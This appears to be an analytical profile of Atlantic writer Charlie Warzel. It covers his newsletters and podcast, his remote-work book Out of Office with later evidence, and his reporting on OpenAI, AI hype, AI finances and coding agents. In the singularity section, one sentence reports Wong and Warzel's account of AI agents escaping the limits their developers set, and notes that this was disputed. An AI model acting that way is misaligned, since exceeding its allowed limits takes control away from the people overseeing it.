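The nine writers were contractors who could take on outside work, and Vox Media reported that their pay would depend partly on hitting subscriber targets. From November 2021, Warzel was a contributing writer, The Atlantic's title for a regular outside contributor. He became a staff writer, and so an employee, a year later. Roush reported the appointment on 23 November 2022 and said that Warzel would start on Monday, 28 November. According to Editor & Publisher, he would cover technology, particularly online extremism and the most powerful platforms, while continuing the newsletter.

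By then the group was breaking up. Nichols also joined the staff, while Molly Jong-Fast went to Vanity Fair and French became a Times columnist in early 2023. Nicholas Thompson, the magazine's chief executive, had told Axios that the newsletters were not a "loss leader" and that he hoped they would help make the company profitable in 2022. The Atlantic did not announce that it had become profitable until 2024, when it also passed a million subscribers.

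In Media Voices' *The Atlantic's Nicholas Thompson on milestones, paywalls and setting future goals* (2024), Thompson then credited the profit to trial subscriptions, price tests and changes to the paywall. He said the company had tried many experiments to find a third source of revenue besides subscriptions and advertising, but had never built a significant one. The magazine sold its newsletters as part of a subscription, so this was not quite a verdict on them. Still, he had once counted on them for profit, and he did not mention them when explaining how the profit came. In the show notes for his September 2026 podcast with Thompson, *The Atlantic’s CEO on AI, Billionaire Owners, and Moonlighting as a Creator*, Kafka described the magazine's "first attempt" at working with creators as something from a few years earlier.

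### From newsletter to video

In November 2025 Warzel also gave the name Galaxy Brain to a weekly video podcast. The first guest was Hank Green, who has made YouTube videos for most of the site's existence, and the two discussed the frustration of knowing that an algorithm is manipulating you, according to MediaPost's *'The Atlantic' Starts Podcast To Make Sense Of The 'Online Firehose'*. The podcast had 33 episodes by mid-2026.

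Warzel told Kafka that he had wanted to learn how YouTube treats people who make videos for it, since he had only ever been a viewer. At BuzzFeed he had liked writing about platforms while also having to find an audience on them. He found that YouTube seemed to judge a new video first by how the channel's existing subscribers responded, and to show it to fewer other people if those subscribers showed little interest. The Atlantic's YouTube subscribers mostly came for conversations about democracy and politics with distinguished guests, so a video about something else started at a disadvantage.

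This pushes a channel to keep making what it is already known for. He had felt similar pressure from some paying readers on Substack, but on YouTube it exists even when nobody complains. He noticed that it also affected his choice of guests, because an expert who knows a subject thoroughly but freezes on camera works less well on the show. He called all this anecdotal, and YouTube discloses little about how its system works.

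### Out of Office

Warzel had worked remotely since 2017, when he and his partner, the writer Anne Helen Petersen, moved from New York to Montana while working for BuzzFeed. Petersen adapted fairly well. Warzel worked 16 hours a day, seven days a week, and broke out in cold sweats on the couch. It took him about eight months to learn to stop. When the pandemic sent office workers home in 2020, the couple saw other people going through the same thing and wrote a book about it, *Out of Office*, which Knopf published in December 2021.

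*Out of Office* starts from the idea that lockdown was a bad trial of remote work, since people were working under duress, often with children at home and nowhere else to go. Warzel and Petersen thought working from home could improve life, but only if employers also changed how much work they expected and how they managed people. Otherwise the job would spread into the rest of the day, as Warzel's had.

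The first of the book's four parts is about flexibility. Out of Office argues that for decades companies used the word to mean their own freedom to cut staff, hire contractors and expect answers at any hour. It distinguishes "boundaries", which each worker has to defend alone, from "guardrails", which the employer sets for everyone. A worker who ignores email at night will look less keen than a colleague who answers it, but neither has to choose if the company stops night-time email altogether. The book also argues for a four-day week with no cut in pay.

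*Out of Office* argues that an employer that calls its staff a family is asking for loyalty it will not return when it needs to cut jobs. The book also blames a good deal of misery on managers who were promoted for being good at something else. They can get by in an office, where they can see who is at a desk, but managing remotely requires them to know what each person is supposed to be doing. The book recommends treating management as a skill, training people in it, and finding other ways to reward staff who have no gift for it.

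The part on office technology is closest to Warzel's other work because it describes how tools change people's behavior. Open-plan offices were supposed to encourage collaboration, and they also saved floor space. Email and chat programs were supposed to save time, but people used that time to send more messages. Workers who fear that nobody can see them working start making a show of it, replying instantly and posting links to prove they are at their desks. Warzel and Petersen want companies to move routine updates from live meetings to documents or messages that people can read when it suits them.

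The last part of *Out of Office* covers community and what people should do with the time they get back. The book argues that many professionals have let work crowd out their friends, neighbours and local organizations. It urges readers to make regular commitments close to home, such as volunteering, and to support public goods like affordable child care.

### How the book has held up

Remote work has lasted, though mostly as a mix of home and office. Jose Maria Barrero, Nicholas Bloom and Steven Davis, economists who survey American workers every month, estimate that people worked about 7 percent of paid days at home in 2019 and more than 60 percent in May 2020. The share then fell and stayed at roughly a quarter from 2023 through 2025, despite many orders to return to the office.

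The best test of hybrid work is a randomized trial at Trip.com, a Chinese travel company, which Bloom, Ruobing Han and James Liang published in *Nature* in 2024. It covered 1,612 graduate employees in Shanghai, in jobs such as software engineering, marketing and finance. For six months from August 2021, those born on odd-numbered days of the month could work from home on Wednesdays and Fridays, while the rest came in all week. The quit rate was one-third lower in the hybrid group, at 4.8 percent compared with 7.2 percent in the office group. The reduction was largest for women, people with long commutes and non-managers. The researchers found no difference in performance reviews or promotions over two years.

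Liang is Trip.com's chairman, but birthdays are hard to manipulate, and the company had no obvious reason to want this answer. Its managers had predicted that hybrid work would lower productivity by 2.6 percent. By the end, they thought it had raised productivity by 1 percent.

The trial supports the book's claim that employers can control staff less closely without losing output. It also bears out one of the book's warnings, because nobody had set up guardrails and some of the work moved into people's free time. In an earlier, 2022 version of the paper, the researchers reported that hybrid staff worked fewer hours on their days at home but more on other days and at weekends. They also sent more messages, even in the office.

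Trip.com's staff still spent three days a week together, so the trial doesn't show that fully remote work succeeds, and the book is probably too hopeful about it. Natalia Emanuel, Emma Harrington and Amanda Pallais studied software engineers at a large American company and found that, before the pandemic, those who sat near their teammates got about a fifth more comments on their code than those whose teams were split between buildings. Most of that advantage, which had helped junior engineers the most, disappeared once everyone worked from home. Training for managers might make up for some of this loss, but new employees also learn from colleagues who don't manage them.

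The evidence for the four-day week is weaker, but favorable so far. In 2025 Wen Fan and colleagues reported on 2,896 employees at 141 organizations that cut working hours for six months without cutting pay. Burnout fell and job satisfaction rose, compared with staff at 12 organizations that kept their usual hours. But the organizations volunteered for the trial, and companies that expect a shorter week to fail are unlikely to do that.

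An obvious objection to the book is that it speaks mainly to office workers. Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated in 2020 that 37 percent of American jobs could be done entirely from home, and that these jobs paid better than average. A rule about meetings does nothing for a nurse or a warehouse worker. Warzel and Petersen knew this, and in the part on community they respond with the hope that professionals who are less consumed by their jobs will have the energy to help others and to support policies that benefit everyone.

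That answer depends on what people do with the extra time. In a survey of 27 countries published in 2023, Cevat Giray Aksoy and colleagues found that working from home saved people an average of 72 minutes of commuting a day. They spent the largest share of that time, 40 percent, on their jobs, about a third on leisure and 11 percent on caring for others. Some of the leisure time may have gone to neighbours and local groups.

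## What has he reported and argued about AI at The Atlantic?

Warzel's first public trouble over AI came after he used it to illustrate a Galaxy Brain newsletter about Alex Jones in August 2022. Instead of his usual agency photograph, he published a picture he had made by typing a description into Midjourney, a generative AI program. Generative AI systems produce text, images, sound or video from a prompt. They learn from enormous collections of human work, and many of the artists whose pictures trained them had never agreed to it.

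Illustrators on Twitter accused The Atlantic of using image-generating software to avoid paying one of them. In "I Went Viral in the Bad Way", Warzel replied that he would otherwise have used another agency photograph, but he took the criticism seriously and said he would stop using such images in the newsletter. The cartoonist Matt Bors told him that the programs upset illustrators because they seemed to make hiring one unnecessary. Warzel's defence was fair as far as his own newsletter went. But publishing the image in a well-known magazine had made such pictures look a little more normal, and his critics were worried about what publishers would do once they looked normal.

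### Ten people inside OpenAI

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Two days later The Atlantic published "Inside the Chaos at OpenAI", by Karen Hao and Warzel. They drew on interviews with ten current and former employees, according to Tech Policy Press, and on research Hao was already doing for a book.

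OpenAI began as a nonprofit whose mission was to create artificial general intelligence (AGI) that would benefit humanity. AGI means an AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can, though definitions vary. In 2019 OpenAI added a commercial company, which the nonprofit's board controlled. Hao and Warzel described a staff that had split over whether the nonprofit or the commercial company mattered more.

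In their account, OpenAI's leaders rushed to release ChatGPT in November 2022 after hearing that a rival, Anthropic, was preparing a chatbot. They told staff to expect a quiet research preview, but ChatGPT had a million users within five days. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, pushed for more commercial products. The staff who policed misuse were overwhelmed, and the release of a stronger model, GPT-4, frustrated the alignment team, whose job was to make AI systems do what people intend. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, grew more worried about the nonprofit's mission and more confident that AGI was close. At one staff retreat, he burned a wooden effigy representing an AI that had turned against human aims.

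The programmer Simon Willison called the article outstanding and thought it strongly supported the theory that Altman lost his job because of the dispute over speed and safety (Willison, 2023). Later accounts make that theory look incomplete. OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and in a summary published in March 2024 the company attributed the firing to a breakdown of trust and ruled out concerns about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI had an interest in that conclusion and did not publish the full findings. But evidence that has come out since also points to concerns about honesty. Sutskever had compiled memos from Slack messages and personnel documents on whether the board was getting an accurate picture of the company, and one of them opened with the word "Lying", according to Tom's Guide's *‘Almost a sociopathic lack of concern’*, which summarized a 2026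 New Yorker investigation.

Safety was still part of the dispute, because the memos also included questions about how the company represented its safety work. The split that Hao and Warzel described was real. Sutskever resigned in May 2024 amid disputes over how much priority safety should get (Fortune, 2026). Jan Leike, who had led alignment work with him, left the same week and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". But the two-camp story fits Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, poorly. She was responsible for getting products out, yet Fortune (2025) listed her with Sutskever among the executives who had questioned whether Altman was fit to lead.

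In *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*, Farrow, one of the New Yorker reporters, praised Hao's work but said the public had still lacked a "definitive understanding" of the alleged proof against Altman. Two days after the firing, ten employees could describe their company, but most of them could not have known what the board had read.

In May 2024 The Atlantic's business side signed a partnership with OpenAI that lets ChatGPT draw on the magazine's articles and link to them. Warzel's articles disclose the partnership in parentheses. In an October 2025 article, the disclosure comes right after a comment from an OpenAI spokesperson, where readers are most likely to need it. His writing about the company has stayed critical since the deal, though readers can't tell whether the partnership has kept anyone from proposing certain stories.

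### Faith in the next version

Two months after the deal, Warzel interviewed Altman and the entrepreneur Arianna Huffington about Thrive AI Health, a company they were starting that would give people personal health advice based on their own medical data. In *AI Has Become a Technology of Faith*, he used the interview to argue that most talk of AI's greatest abilities concerned a theoretical future, and that the industry's leaders treated every present fault as something a later version would fix. He thought they were making a sales pitch that customers could accept only on trust, though he did not accuse them of lying.

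At the end of the interview he asked the pair why people should trust them. Huffington answered that the coach would be personal enough to change people's habits, which the health system fails to do. Altman said that people want technology to make them healthier. Warzel found both answers earnest. The critic Alan Jacobs, who blogs as ayjay (2024), was exasperated: "They didn't answer the question!" Jacobs was right, since they had explained why the product might be useful but not why people should hand over their medical records. The evasion suited Warzel's thesis, but readers would have learned more if he had asked a follow-up question, such as who would hold the data.

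The essay conflates two kinds of faith, the belief that the models will improve and the trust that companies will use people's data and dependence well. Anyone could check the first by waiting, and the models did improve, but that improvement doesn't show that the companies deserve trust. Such trust matters more now than when Warzel wrote, because in January 2026 OpenAI began inviting people to connect their medical records to ChatGPT.

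### "Good enough" and the Riemann hypothesis

*AI Is a Mass-Delusion Event* (Warzel, 2025) opens with a former television anchor interviewing an AI avatar of Joaquin Oliver, a teenager who died in the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida. The avatar's voice and dialogue were modelled on Oliver's writing and home videos. Its movements were stiff, and its voice rose to a shriek when it was meant to sound excited. Warzel wondered how many people had needed to agree that this was a good idea. He argued that, three years after ChatGPT's release, one of AI's lasting effects was to make people feel they were losing their minds.

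Bownds (2025), in a post also titled *AI is a Mass-Delusion Event*, reprinted the essay's closing passage, in which Warzel asked what would happen if generative AI turned out to be "just good enough", useful to many people but neither revolutionary nor a fraud. He wrote that the models predicted plausible text rather than thinking, and that there was "little compelling evidence" that they would get much further without a research breakthrough. They might never stop making things up or develop real creative ingenuity, he suggested, and society might then reorganize its schools, economy and culture around a technology that never delivered on its largest promises.

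He wrote this days after OpenAI released GPT-5 to a lukewarm reception, and he posed most of it as a question. Still, there was better evidence of progress than he acknowledged. A month earlier, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score.

Then in November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed that mathematicians had tried to prove for more than 160 years. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). Alpöge guided the approach until, near the end, Claude "far outpaced" him, as Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him saying in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the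 Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Alpöge's guidance contributed, but the proof still refutes Warzel's doubt about creative ingenuity, at least in mathematics. It also shows that describing models as text predictors explains how they produce an answer but sets no obvious limit on how good the answer can be.

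Warzel's doubt about errors is a separate issue. The proof checker Lean rejects any false step, so a model that is often wrong can keep trying until its proof passes. A student asking about history or a patient asking about a lump has no such checker.

Several of the essay's social claims don't depend on the forecast. The Parkland avatar disturbed people although the software was poor. Students can let a chatbot do their thinking whether or not it can also prove theorems, and they are more likely to if it is good. But the tragedy Warzel ended on, in which people give all this up for very little, does depend on the forecast. If AI produces major discoveries, the losses may still be too great, but someone has to weigh them against the gains. The word "delusion" also fits badly, since the people who expected the models to become far more capable were right.

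### How an AI crash would happen

Warzel and his Atlantic colleague Matteo Wong wrote about AI's finances in "Here's How the AI Crash Happens", published on 30 October 2025. Since ChatGPT appeared, technology companies had grown from 22 percent to about a third of the value of the S&P 500 share index, and OpenAI was reportedly considering a stock-market listing at a valuation of up to $1 trillion.

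They feared that debt could spread losses from AI to people who had never bought a technology share. Investment firms borrow to build data centres and rent them to technology companies. Lenders can bundle the expected rent into securities and sell them, so that pension funds and insurers end up with a stake in AI without having chosen one. The chips in the data centres lose value within a few years. If AI earned less than expected, tenants would stop expanding, the buildings and chips would be worth less than the loans against them, and the losses would pass to the funds and insurers holding the securities. Falling share prices would also make households spend less.

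No such crash had come by December 2026. The article's most striking claim was that AI spending had accounted for 92 percent of US economic growth in the first half of 2025. The figure comes from a calculation by Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, but he counted all investment in computing equipment and software, including much that was unrelated to AI.

It also measured something different from what most readers would assume. Suppose an economy grows by $100 billion in a year in which companies spend an extra $92 billion on computers. Computers then "account for" 92 percent of growth. But if $60 billion of that went on imported chips, the national accounts subtract that amount as imports, so the spending added only $32 billion to what the country produced. Some of the workers, such as electricians, would have had other work anyway, so the true gain is smaller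 still.

Furman calculated that kind of gain in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026). He estimated that building data centres, where most of the money goes on imports, had so far raised US GDP by about 0.3 percent, and that the accompanying stock-market boom brought the total to about 0.6 percent. The 0.3 percent doesn't contradict Wong and Warzel's 92 percent, which is a share of growth rather than an addition to the size of the economy, but it gives a better idea of what the country would lack without the boom. An end to construction alone would therefore hurt much less than their figure suggests. Furman's estimate does not affect their argument about debt, and it gives some support to their point about share prices, which account for about half of the gain he found.

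### Coding agents and panic

By early 2026 Warzel had changed his mind about AI, though less about the people selling it. In February he told Anil Dash, a software entrepreneur and veteran blogger, that coding agents were the first "paradigm shift" since chatbots, according to StationLM's *The AI-Panic Cycle* (2026). Unlike a chatbot, which replies to messages, a coding agent takes on a task, writes and runs programs on the user's computer, checks whether they worked and keeps going until they do. Warzel had used one to update his blog, and he enjoyed telling a computer to do a computer's work rather than imitate a therapist.

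The same episode covered an essay by the AI executive Matt Shumer that drew 83 million views on X in six days. Shumer compared the moment to February 2020, just before Covid shut the world down. Warzel pointed out that Shumer had a stake in the industry and that calling a product dangerous is good marketing. He then asked whether AI executives were "afraid of their own shadow", and why they would panic when the product improved if they had set out to transform the world.

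Jasmine Sun, who writes about the culture of San Francisco's AI companies, offered an answer on the podcast a week later. In StationLM's *What Do the People Building AI Believe?* (2026), she explained that many early researchers went into AI because they feared superhuman machines and wanted to understand them in time to prevent a disaster. Someone with that motive can build the technology and be alarmed by its progress without contradiction. Warzel was right that alarm can be profitable, but that can be true whether or not the alarm is justified.

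Dash had a good explanation of why people misunderstand each other when they argue about AI. He said it spares programmers drudgery but takes the enjoyable part of the work away from writers and illustrators. That would also account for the anger over the Alex Jones picture, which Warzel had seen as a quick way to finish a newsletter.

With Sun, Warzel looked back at predictions from ten years earlier that nobody would know what was real, which he had helped publicize with his 2018 profile of Aviv Ovadya. He now thought they had "basically come true" but that living with the result felt much less dramatic than anyone had imagined. In April he and the New York Times reporter Tiffany Hsu discussed AI-made influencers and a fatigue so deep that many people no longer care whether what they see is real, according to the episode notes in The Atlantic's *Galaxy Brain* (2025). This is close to Ovadya's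 "reality apathy" and just as hard to verify, because someone who shares a fake may not care that it is fake or may not have noticed.

### Whose singularity?

Warzel's 2026 essay "The Feeling of Control Slipping Away", which also circulated as *AI is causing a crisis of agency*, described a general fear of being manipulated. Companies market by stealth, bots make opinions seem more popular than they are, and people suspect that anything odd is a "psyop", a covert attempt to influence them. Meanwhile, the industry promises an internet full of agents acting in people's place. Warzel argued that even people who enjoy these tools are living through a "crisis of agency".

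In July 2026 Altman said that the singularity had arrived, ABC News reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). The word usually means the point at which AI improves too fast for people to foresee or control what follows. Wong and Warzel gave it another sense in "The Singularity Is Not What It Seems". They first described AI agents that had escaped the limits their developers set, something Sun had assured Warzel was not happening. They then turned to students handing in AI-written papers and getting AI-written comments back, politicians using synthetic versions of their own voices, and towns that felt powerless against enormous data centres. The essay ends with the line "It's not God in the machine; it's us." If events now seemed out of control, Wong and Warzel argued, people had made them so through the incentives they created and the money they spent.

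A reply in the technology press agreed that humans were responsible but was more optimistic, arguing that people can change the incentives they built and that the power source for a data centre is a political choice. It also argued that platforms had damaged public trust long before ChatGPT, a point Warzel would find hard to dispute after a decade of reporting on them. It mainly argued that once a technology becomes essential, governments and customers demand cheaper and more open versions, so no single company stays in control. Investors may lose everything, as railway investors did, while the technology stays in use.

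Railways and electricity did go roughly that way after decades of regulation, but Google still dominates internet search, which has been essential for more than twenty years. Neither side says enough about who "us" is. A family living beside a new data centre did not design the incentives behind it, and the people who did are few and easy to name. According to Fortune, in the same month as Altman's announcement, more than 1,100 employees of the leading AI companies, including co-founders of Anthropic, signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. They evidently believed particular people could still slow it down.

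### Extinction, alignment and regulation

Warzel told the television host Chris Hayes in May 2026 that the amount of money going into AI kept him awake more than the prospect of human extinction did, according to StationLM's *Chris Hayes on Calibrating Your AI Anxiety* (2026). Investors expect a return on a scale never seen before. AI can provide one only if it works extremely well, in which case it will probably displace a great many workers faster than any government can respond. Hayes added that there could instead be a bust that ruins people who had nothing to do with AI. He reminded Warzel that the railways had been both transformative and a bubble, with a depression in 1893.

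This ranks Warzel's worries but gives no reason to think extinction unlikely. He borrowed the best-known image of AI causing extinction, the "paperclip maximizer", an imaginary AI that destroys humanity because someone told it to make as many paperclips as possible. In his own version, a society stops writing and brainstorming and so loses the habit of thought on which everything else depends. He raised a study suggesting that ten minutes with a chatbot could impair people's problem-solving, though ten minutes is far too short to show the gradual loss of a skill. Hayes never gives AI the creative thinking in his own work, but he does use it for chores such as finding unanswered emails.

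Warzel has reported other people's disagreements about alignment, at OpenAI in 2023 and in his conversation with Sun in 2026. In his conversations with Dash, Sun and Hayes, he didn't say how hard he thinks the problem is or propose a way to regulate AI. Hayes suggested a body like the Federal Reserve or the Food and Drug Administration, in which experts make technical decisions under democratic control, so that neither Congress nor the president has to approve each model. Dash thought American lawmakers would do nothing, so he wanted programmers to build an alternative open model trained only on material whose owners had consented.

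Warzel liked Dash's idea but doubted it could compete with the companies' money and with managers who order their staff to use AI. He was more hopeful about public resistance. He said that joining Facebook had seemed harmless, whereas many people feel that AI is being forced on them. In an NBC News poll he cited to Hayes, 46 percent of voters viewed AI negatively and 26 percent positively, a worse rating than the immigration enforcement agency ICE received.
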